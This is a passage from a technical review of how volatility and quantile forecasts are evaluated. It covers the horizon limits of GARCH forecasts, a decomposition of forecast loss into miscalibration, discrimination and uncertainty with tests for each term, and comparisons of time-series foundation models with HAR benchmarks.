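GARCH forecasts can develop this fault as the horizon lengthens. Suppose the true α + β is 0.95 and the forecaster uses 0.97 but gets everything else right, including tomorrow's variance. The forecast for k days ahead keeps 0.97^(k−1) of tomorrow's distance from the mean, while the true expected variance keeps 0.95^(k−1). The slope is therefore (0.95/0.97)^(k−1), which is 1 for tomorrow, 0.83 at ten days and 0.55 at thirty. From 35 days on, the slope is below one half and a constant variance has the lower MSE, even though the forecast is still perfectly correlated with the true expected variance.

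The later version of Breitung and Knüppel's work includes another test, for forecasts with errors of their own. As Conrad and colleagues describe it, the test assumes that the forecast equals the best possible forecast plus unrelated noise, and its null hypothesis is b ≤ 0.5 instead of b = 0. Rejecting b ≤ 0.5 is evidence that the forecast as issued beats the mean, whereas rejecting b = 0 is evidence only that outcomes are still predictable at that horizon.

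The two limits can be far apart. Conrad and colleagues give the example of a series in which 80% of each deviation from the mean carries over to the next quarter, and of forecasts whose noise variance is 6.9% of the variance of the series. At six quarters the slope is one half and the forecast only ties with the mean, but without the noise its MSE would be 6.9% lower. They also applied Breitung and Knüppel's approach to the European Central Bank's inflation projections and found them uninformative beyond three quarters, although the projections were unbiased and had no significant error of scale.

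### A limit for one method, or for all

Any estimated limit applies to a particular forecasting method. Breitung and Knüppel note that a richer procedure may find information where a poorer one found none. In Galbraith and Kisinbay's table, for example, GARCH still beat the sample variance at thirty days when the autoregression did not. *How Relevant is Volatility Forecasting for Financial Risk Management?*, by Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold, raised this objection to earlier work on volatility horizons, arguing that its results depend on both the predictability of volatility and the assumed model. They proposed a procedure that does not depend on a model.

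*On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) defines a limit on how much any forecast of the whole probability distribution can improve on the unconditional distribution, when forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome. The limit is the mutual information between the outcome and the data available to the forecaster, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If it is small at some horizon, a more complex model cannot help much. An analyst still has to estimate it from data, which is difficult for the same reason that the tests lack power at long horizons.

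Catt also notes that predictability need not decline steadily. A seasonal series might be predictable one to seven months ahead and again at eleven to thirteen, but not in between. Breitung and Knüppel's procedure would stop at seven. For a stationary series, however, such gaps appear only if the forecaster ignores part of the past. A forecaster predicting December's value in April has all the data that were available in January, so the best April forecast cannot be worse than the best January forecast.

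### The mean a forecaster could have known

The 2018 tests use the mean of the evaluation sample as the benchmark. The published version, *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2021), adds a second class of tests that compare the forecast with the recursive mean, the average of all data up to the time of the forecast. Galbraith and Kisinbay had updated their benchmark in the same way. Breitung and Knüppel show that the comparison with the recursive mean also reduces to a simple regression with standard critical values.

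Let m_t be the recursive mean. To ask whether the forecast adds anything to it, combine the two with weights λ and 1 − λ, where λ is now a weight and not the measure of power above. This gives the regression

v_t − m_t = λ·(h_t − m_t) + e_t,

which has no intercept. A positive λ means that the forecast contains information that the recursive mean lacks, and a λ above one half means that it has the lower MSE.

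The choice of mean can reverse the result. The forecast with a slope of 0.4 lost to the evaluation-sample mean of 1 but beat an earlier average of 1.3. If the recursive mean had stayed at about 1.3 throughout, the weight λ would be (0.10 + 0.09)/(0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.56.

Almost half of the numerator, the 0.09, comes from the difference in level between the old data and the new. It rightly counts in the forecast's favor, but a change in level is a single event, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from a t-statistic over 1,000 days.

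If an analyst re-estimates both the model and the mean on a growing sample, an uninformative forecast converges to its benchmark, and the comparison again has the zero variance that affects nested models. Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, avoids this at any fixed horizon. The usual statistic is the difference between two averages that become identical under the null hypothesis. Pitarakis splits the sample into two unequal parts and replaces one average with the midpoint of the two parts' means. The midpoint estimates the same quantity with a slightly different variance, so the difference does not vanish and the statistic has a standard normal distribution. The method remains valid with very persistent predictors, but the theory covers linear regressions and not GARCH.

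## 2021 to 2026: Measuring calibration and information separately

A volatility forecast can have a higher loss than the constant-variance benchmark because it contains no information, or because it contains plenty but is too high, too low or too variable. Breitung and Knüppel's slope test rules out the second reason by assuming that the forecast has no systematic errors. Meteorologists have long separated the two by splitting the average loss into parts, and since 2021 statisticians have extended the split to other kinds of forecast. In 2026 Dimitriadis and Puke worked out how to test each part.

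### Three parts of an average loss

The split needs three average losses over the same days. S is the loss of the forecast as issued. S_C is the loss of the recalibrated forecast a + b·h_t, with a and b fitted to those days. S_R is the loss of a constant reference forecast, which for MSE and QLIKE is the mean of the outcomes. The three parts are miscalibration (MCB), discrimination (DSC) and uncertainty (UNC):

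MCB = S − S_C

DSC = S_R − S_C

UNC = S_R

Adding them up gives

S = MCB − DSC + UNC.

Miscalibration is the loss that the forecaster could have avoided by shifting and rescaling the forecasts. Discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts improve on always forecasting the mean. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every forecast of a series. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this split for squared error in 1973, under the names calibration, resolution and uncertainty.

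Subtracting UNC from both sides gives S − S_R = MCB − DSC, so a forecast beats the constant exactly when its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration.

Under squared error, S_R is Var(v) and S_C is (1 − R²)Var(v), so

DSC = R²·Var(v) = b²·Var(h)

MCB = bias² + (1 − b)²·Var(h).

Miscalibration is thus the sum of the mean and slope components of 1969, and the old residual component is UNC − DSC. For a forecast that varies at all, DSC is zero only if b = 0, which is the zero-slope hypothesis. MCB is zero only if the bias is zero and b = 1, which is the calibration hypothesis. Both F statistics are ratios of these terms:

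zero-slope F = (n − 2) × DSC/(UNC − DSC)

calibration F = [(n − 2)/2] × MCB/(UNC − DSC).

In the example of 1,000 days with a slope of 0.4, UNC is 2.50, DSC is 0.04 and MCB is 0.09. Both F statistics are large, at 16 and 18, and the forecast does worse than the constant because MCB is larger than DSC.

The split also works for QLIKE, and it explains why the forecast that was always twice the true variance beat the constant on QLIKE but lost to it on MSE. Its miscalibration is smaller than its discrimination under QLIKE (0.193 against 0.223) but larger under MSE (2.125 against 0.5625).

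### Fitting the line with the same loss

Least squares is the right way to find a and b if the loss is squared error, but the values it gives generally don't minimise QLIKE. For QLIKE, Dimitriadis and Puke instead choose the a and b that minimise the average QLIKE of a + b·h_t.

| Day | Outcome | Forecast | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.95 |

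The least-squares line has a slope of 1.19 and an intercept of −0.19. It lowers the MSE from 0.060 to 0.045, but on the first day it predicts only a quarter of the actual variance, which QLIKE penalises heavily. Average QLIKE rises from 0.023 to 0.558, above the 0.408 from always forecasting the mean outcome. Using this line would therefore give meaningless values of −0.53 for miscalibration and −0.15 for discrimination.

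Neither MCB nor DSC can be negative when the line is fitted with the same loss that scores the forecasts. The possible lines include the forecast itself (a = 0 and b = 1) and the flat line at the mean (b = 0). The fitted line has the lowest average loss of all of them, so S_C cannot exceed S or S_R. Dimitriadis and Puke also prove that, if the best line is unique, MCB is zero only if the fitted line reproduces the forecast on every day, and DSC is zero only if the fitted line is flat.

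### Testing for zero and comparing two forecasts

Because the estimates cannot be negative, they are positive in almost every sample, including samples where the true value is zero. Graham Elliott and Allan Timmermann complained in 2016 that nobody had an objective standard for how large or small the terms should be, and Dimitriadis and Puke's distributions provide one.

If the true value of a term is positive, its estimate is approximately normal in large samples. Errors in a and b don't affect this distribution because the average loss is flat around its minimum, so a small error in b changes the loss only in proportion to the error squared.

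If the true value is zero, only these squared errors remain. The estimate then shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, and n times the estimate follows a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, with one term for DSC and two for MCB. In the simplest case, with squared error, constant variance and independent outcomes, n·DSC/Var(v) equals n·R², as in Engle's test with one lag, and follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If the errors have unequal variances or are correlated, the weights change, and Dimitriadis and Puke estimate them with a Newey-West-type correction.

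In the 1,000-day example, the DSC estimate is 0.04, above the 0.0096 threshold for significance. The normal approximation gives a standard error of about 0.02, so the ratio of the estimate to its standard error is 2.0. This is half the slope's t-statistic of 4.0 because DSC depends on the square of b. The normal approximation is suitable for a confidence interval around a clearly positive DSC, but using it to test whether DSC is zero would discard most of the evidence.

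An analyst who compares two forecasts does not know in advance which distribution applies. Their discriminations could be equal because both are zero or because both have the same positive value. Dimitriadis and Puke combine three p-values. Call p₊ the p-value for equality from the normal distribution, and p₁ and p₂ the p-values for the hypotheses that the first and the second term are zero. The overall p-value is

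p = max[p₊, 2·min(p₁, p₂)], or 1 if that is smaller.

The test therefore rejects equality only if the two terms differ significantly and at least one is clearly above zero. If p₊ is 0.03, p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.60, the combined p-value is 0.03. If p₁ is 0.20 instead, the combined p-value is 0.40. The same formula applies to miscalibration.

In 5,000 simulations of each setting, with 500 observations each, these tests for mean forecasts rejected true hypotheses no more often than the nominal rate of 10%. When two forecasts differed in only one term, the test of that term detected the difference more often than the Diebold-Mariano test, which uses the total loss and therefore includes the noise in the other term.

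Dimitriadis and Puke compared the inflation forecasts of American professional forecasters with those of households in the Michigan Survey of Consumers, over 154 quarters from 1982 to 2020. The professionals had a lower average squared error, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.284). Both groups had similar miscalibration. The professionals' forecasts discriminated significantly better (p = 0.037), and there was no significant evidence that the households' forecasts discriminated at all.

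### Four models of stock-index futures

Dimitriadis and Puke's second application uses E-mini futures, S&P 500 contracts that trade almost around the clock. They estimated four models on data from 2000 to 2007, kept the parameters fixed, and forecast the next day's variance on 3,617 days from January 2008 to January 2022. Two of the models, GARCH(1,1) and GJR-GARCH, use only daily returns. GJR-GARCH lets variance react differently to falls than to rises. The other two models use realised variance built from five-minute returns.

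One of these is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009 and which has become the standard benchmark for forecasts of realised variance. In the version used here, it predicts the square root of the next day's realised variance from three averages:

forecast of √v_t = w₀ + w₁·(√v yesterday) + w₂·(average √v over the last 5 days) + w₃·(average √v over the last 22 days).

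Least squares gives the four coefficients. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, yesterday gets a weight of 0.47, each of the four days before it 0.07, and each of the seventeen days before those 0.01. The weights fall steeply and then level off, which imitates how shocks fade quickly at first and then slowly, a pattern GARCH(1,1) misses. The fourth model, MIDAS, also averages past realised volatility, but over 20 days and with weights that change smoothly.

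These are the QLIKE results for HAR and GARCH:

| Model | p-value, calibration test | QLIKE | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.001 | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 |
| GARCH | 0.991 | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 |

HAR clearly fails the calibration test and GARCH passes it almost perfectly, but HAR has a significantly lower loss. HAR loses 0.034 through miscalibration but gains 0.781 over GARCH in discrimination, 23 times as much. The test can detect such a small miscalibration because the sample covers fourteen years.

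The fault may come from squaring a forecast of √v_t. The average of a squared quantity is larger than the square of its average, so squaring even a good forecast of √v_t gives a variance forecast that is too low, unless the forecaster corrects for it. This error would be easy to fix. GARCH's disadvantage is harder to fix because the model uses only daily returns.

The constant has an average loss of 8.473. The loss is 79% lower for HAR and 70% lower for GARCH. All four models have significantly positive discrimination. The constant is the average over the evaluation period, so the models would have beaten a constant chosen in 2008 by at least as much.

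### The rule that passes and forecasts worst

Banks also forecast quantiles, such as the 1% quantile, the return that the market should fall below on only 1% of days. Dimitriadis and Puke score quantile forecasts with the check loss. For the 1% quantile, this loss is 0.99 times the gap when the return falls below the forecast and 0.01 times the gap when it lies above. They recalibrate the forecasts with a line fitted under the same loss, and test calibration by testing whether the line's intercept a is 0 and its slope b is 1.

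Quantiles from HAR and GARCH were calculated by assuming normal shocks. They were compared with quantiles from historical simulation, a slow-moving method used by banks and based on the last 250 daily returns.

| Method | p-value, calibration test | Check loss | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.003 | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 5.579 |
| GARCH | 0.006 | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 5.579 |
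| Historical simulation | 0.321 | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.579 |

Historical simulation is the only method of the three that passes, and it has by far the highest loss. It improves on a constant quantile by 8%, compared with 28% for HAR.

A bank that relied on HAR or GARCH would still have underestimated its risk, because returns fell below HAR's 1% forecast on 2.3% of days and below GARCH's on 1.8%. Historical simulation came closer, at 1.3%. But a bank can correct a forecast that consistently underestimates risk, whereas no adjustment can make historical simulation react to a crisis in time. With the best linear correction for each, the loss would be 3.75 for HAR and 5.04 for historical simulation.

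The calibration test has little power against a forecast that hardly varies. A broader test, which also checks whether breaches of the forecast on the previous four days help to predict the next one, rejects historical simulation with a p-value of 0.002. At the 5% quantile, which provides more breaches to test, historical simulation also fails the ordinary calibration test, while HAR and GARCH pass. Dimitriadis and Puke argue that relying on such tests is a serious shortcoming of banking regulation, because a regulator could reject the most accurate model and accept the least accurate.

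Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, tested GARCH(1,1) forecasts of the 1%, 2.5% and 5% quantiles of S&P 500 returns one to ten days ahead. They combined all thirty regressions, one for each quantile and horizon, in a single calibration test to avoid the false rejections that thirty separate tests would produce. The test rejected calibration, and the miscalibration was worse at longer horizons and more extreme quantiles. The forecasts underestimated risk in calm periods and overestimated it in turbulent ones, as happens when forecasts vary too much.

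### A line or a staircase

Before 2026, the usual way to recalibrate a forecast when measuring calibration and information separately was isotonic regression, which Timo Dimitriadis, Tilmann Gneiting and Alexander Jordan proposed for probability forecasts in 2021. Gneiting and Johannes Resin extended it to forecasts of means and quantiles in 2023. Isotonic regression assumes only that the average outcome does not fall as the forecast rises. The analyst sorts the days by forecast and, wherever a higher forecast has a lower outcome, replaces the outcomes of the neighbouring days with their average. The analyst repeats this until the values never fall as the forecast rises, and the resulting step function is the recalibrated forecast.

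The isotonic staircase can follow a curve that a straight line misses, but it cannot slope downwards. It also guarantees that neither term is negative. The five invented days at the start of the report show the difference, because the GARCH forecast was lowest on the day with the largest loss. A straight line fitted to the five squared returns has a slope of −8.9 and an R² of 0.84. Its discrimination is 9.0 out of an uncertainty of 10.8, which looks excellent even though the forecast was wrong about the direction. As with R², an analyst has to check the sign of b separately. The isotonic fit averages all five days into one flat step, so its discrimination is zero.

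The disadvantage of the staircase is that it fits noise. Suppose that the outcomes are independent, their variance is Var(v) and the forecast is useless. The straight line then has an average DSC of about Var(v)/n. The isotonic fit has an average DSC of

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) × Var(v)/n,

which for 1,000 days is about 6.5 times as large. With Var(v) = 2.5, chance alone produces a DSC of 0.016, compared with 0.0025 for the line. That is 40% of the real discrimination in the example with a slope of 0.4.

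Analysts would need the large-sample distribution of the isotonic terms to allow for this excess, but Dimitriadis and Puke say it remains unclear, especially for time series. They also plotted the errors of their fitted lines against the forecasts and found no evidence of curvature for the variance models. When forecasts show clear curvature, they suggest adding the squared forecast to the regression, which keeps their tests valid. The isotonic fit is still useful for spotting curvature on a chart, but the linear fit is a better basis for a p-value.

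### Pretrained models and the missing constant

Since 2025, economists have been testing time-series foundation models on volatility. These neural networks learn from large collections of series about weather, energy, retail sales and other subjects, then forecast a new series without being fitted to it.

Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, compared nine time series foundation models with eight econometric models at forecasting the volatility of 40 American shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts one, five and 22 trading days ahead. Brini reports Diebold-Mariano tests based on QLIKE and the calibration test of a = 0 and b = 1, with Newey-West standard errors. The study also uses the model confidence set, a procedure that removes models until it cannot distinguish the remaining ones from the best. The main benchmark is Log-HAR,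 the HAR model applied to logarithms. The study does not test whether the slope is zero, and none of the 17 models is a constant or a historical average.

The smallest foundation model, Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), was the only one with a lower average QLIKE than Log-HAR at every horizon, by 1.1% to 1.6%. At one day ahead, the calibration test rejected TTM for 88% of the assets and Log-HAR for 2%. As with the futures, the model that the test rejected more often had the lower loss.

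Here, though, TTM's advantage comes mostly from calibration. Most of the models forecast √v_t, which the calibration regressions also use, but QLIKE uses variances. Brini squared these forecasts without correcting them, so they were too low as variance forecasts. On average across assets, realised variance exceeded the squared forecast by 3% to 72%, depending on the model and the horizon. TTM's forecasts happened to be closer to the right level. When Brini adjusted the level of every model's forecasts, TTM's advantage over Log-HAR disappeared at one and five days ahead and remained only at 22. Recalibrating every model with a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression also brought several other foundation models up to TTM's accuracy at one day ahead.

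The regression results can be used to estimate roughly how a constant forecast would have done. For an unbiased forecast, the ratio of its MSE to the MSE of the mean is 1 − R²(2b − 1)/b². The next table applies this formula to the averages across the 50 assets, so it describes a typical asset only approximately.

| Model | R², 1 day | Slope, 1 day | R², 22 days | Slope, 22 days | Implied MSE against the mean, 22 days |
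|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.525 | 0.943 | 0.044 | 0.352 | 11% higher |
| Log-HAR | 0.519 | 1.036 | 0.059 | 0.502 | about equal |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.535 | 1.042 | 0.065 | 0.624 | 4% lower |
| Toto | 0.469 | 0.748 | 0.046 | 0.296 | 21% higher |
| TTM | 0.521 | 1.010 | 0.078 | 0.670 | 6% lower |

For the next day, all five forecasts easily beat the mean. At 22 days, nine of the 17 models have an average slope below one half, so the mean of the evaluation period would probably have had a lower MSE than these models. Any bias would make the models look even worse. The main benchmark, Log-HAR, only ties with the mean at that horizon, so a model that narrowly beats it may be hardly better than a constant. Because the models did not include a constant, it is unknown how a mean calculated from earlier data would have done.

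Differences between the models were hard to detect on individual assets. At the one-day horizon, HAR-J, a HAR model with an extra term for price jumps, had a QLIKE 18% higher than Log-HAR's. It was significantly worse in Diebold-Mariano tests for only 11 of the 50 assets, although each asset had at least 1,764 forecasts.

The pretrained models may also have trained on data from the evaluation period, so the test may not be fully out of sample. Their developers released them in 2024 and 2025, after much of that period, and do not fully document the training data. Brini cannot rule out that the models memorised the outcomes but considers it unlikely, because most of them did not beat Log-HAR and the one that did has the least capacity to memorise.

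Goel, Pasricha and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting*, tested an earlier version of one of these models, Google's TimesFM, on 21 stock indices from 2000 to 2021. Without further training it was a reasonable baseline. After they repeatedly retrained it on recent data, it significantly outperformed three econometric models: HAR, a long-memory model called ARFIMA, and a version of GARCH that uses realised variance. It did so in both Diebold-Mariano tests and the Giacomini-White test, which can also check whether information available beforehand predicts which forecast will do better. All three econometric models react to recent volatility, so this comparison does not include a constant-variance forecast either.

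An older study, *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, also measured progress against HAR. One day ahead, its neural networks had an MSE about 5% lower than HAR's, a difference that was often significant in Diebold-Mariano tests, while its random forests only matched HAR. Leaving out the constant-variance benchmark is reasonable for next-day forecasts, where HAR explains about half of the variation. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* gives the usual argument against long averages, that they contain stale data, although short averages are noisier.

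The constant is harder to beat once trading costs are included. Brini calculated the benefit to an investor who adjusts a holding every day to keep its volatility at 20% a year. With no trading costs, a perfect forecast is worth 4% of wealth a year, Log-HAR's one-day forecasts 3.54%, and TTM's 3.57%. Paying the full bid-ask spread on every adjustment lowers the figures for Log-HAR and TTM to 2.57% and 2.78%, and none of the 17 models exceeds 2.80%.

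An investor with a constant forecast never adjusts the holding and so has no trading costs in this calculation. If the constant equals the average variance, Brini's formula values it at 8% × (m − 0.5), where m is the average of √v_t divided by the square root of the average of v_t. For the average share in the data, the mean realised variance is 1.66 times the median. If realised variance is roughly lognormal, m is then about 0.88 and the constant is worth about 3.0%. This is only an estimate, and it uses an average the investor could not have known exactly in advance, but it is higher than the value of any model's one-day forecasts after full trading costs. An investor who moves only 15% of the way to the new target each day would do better with TTM, which is then worth 3.28%.
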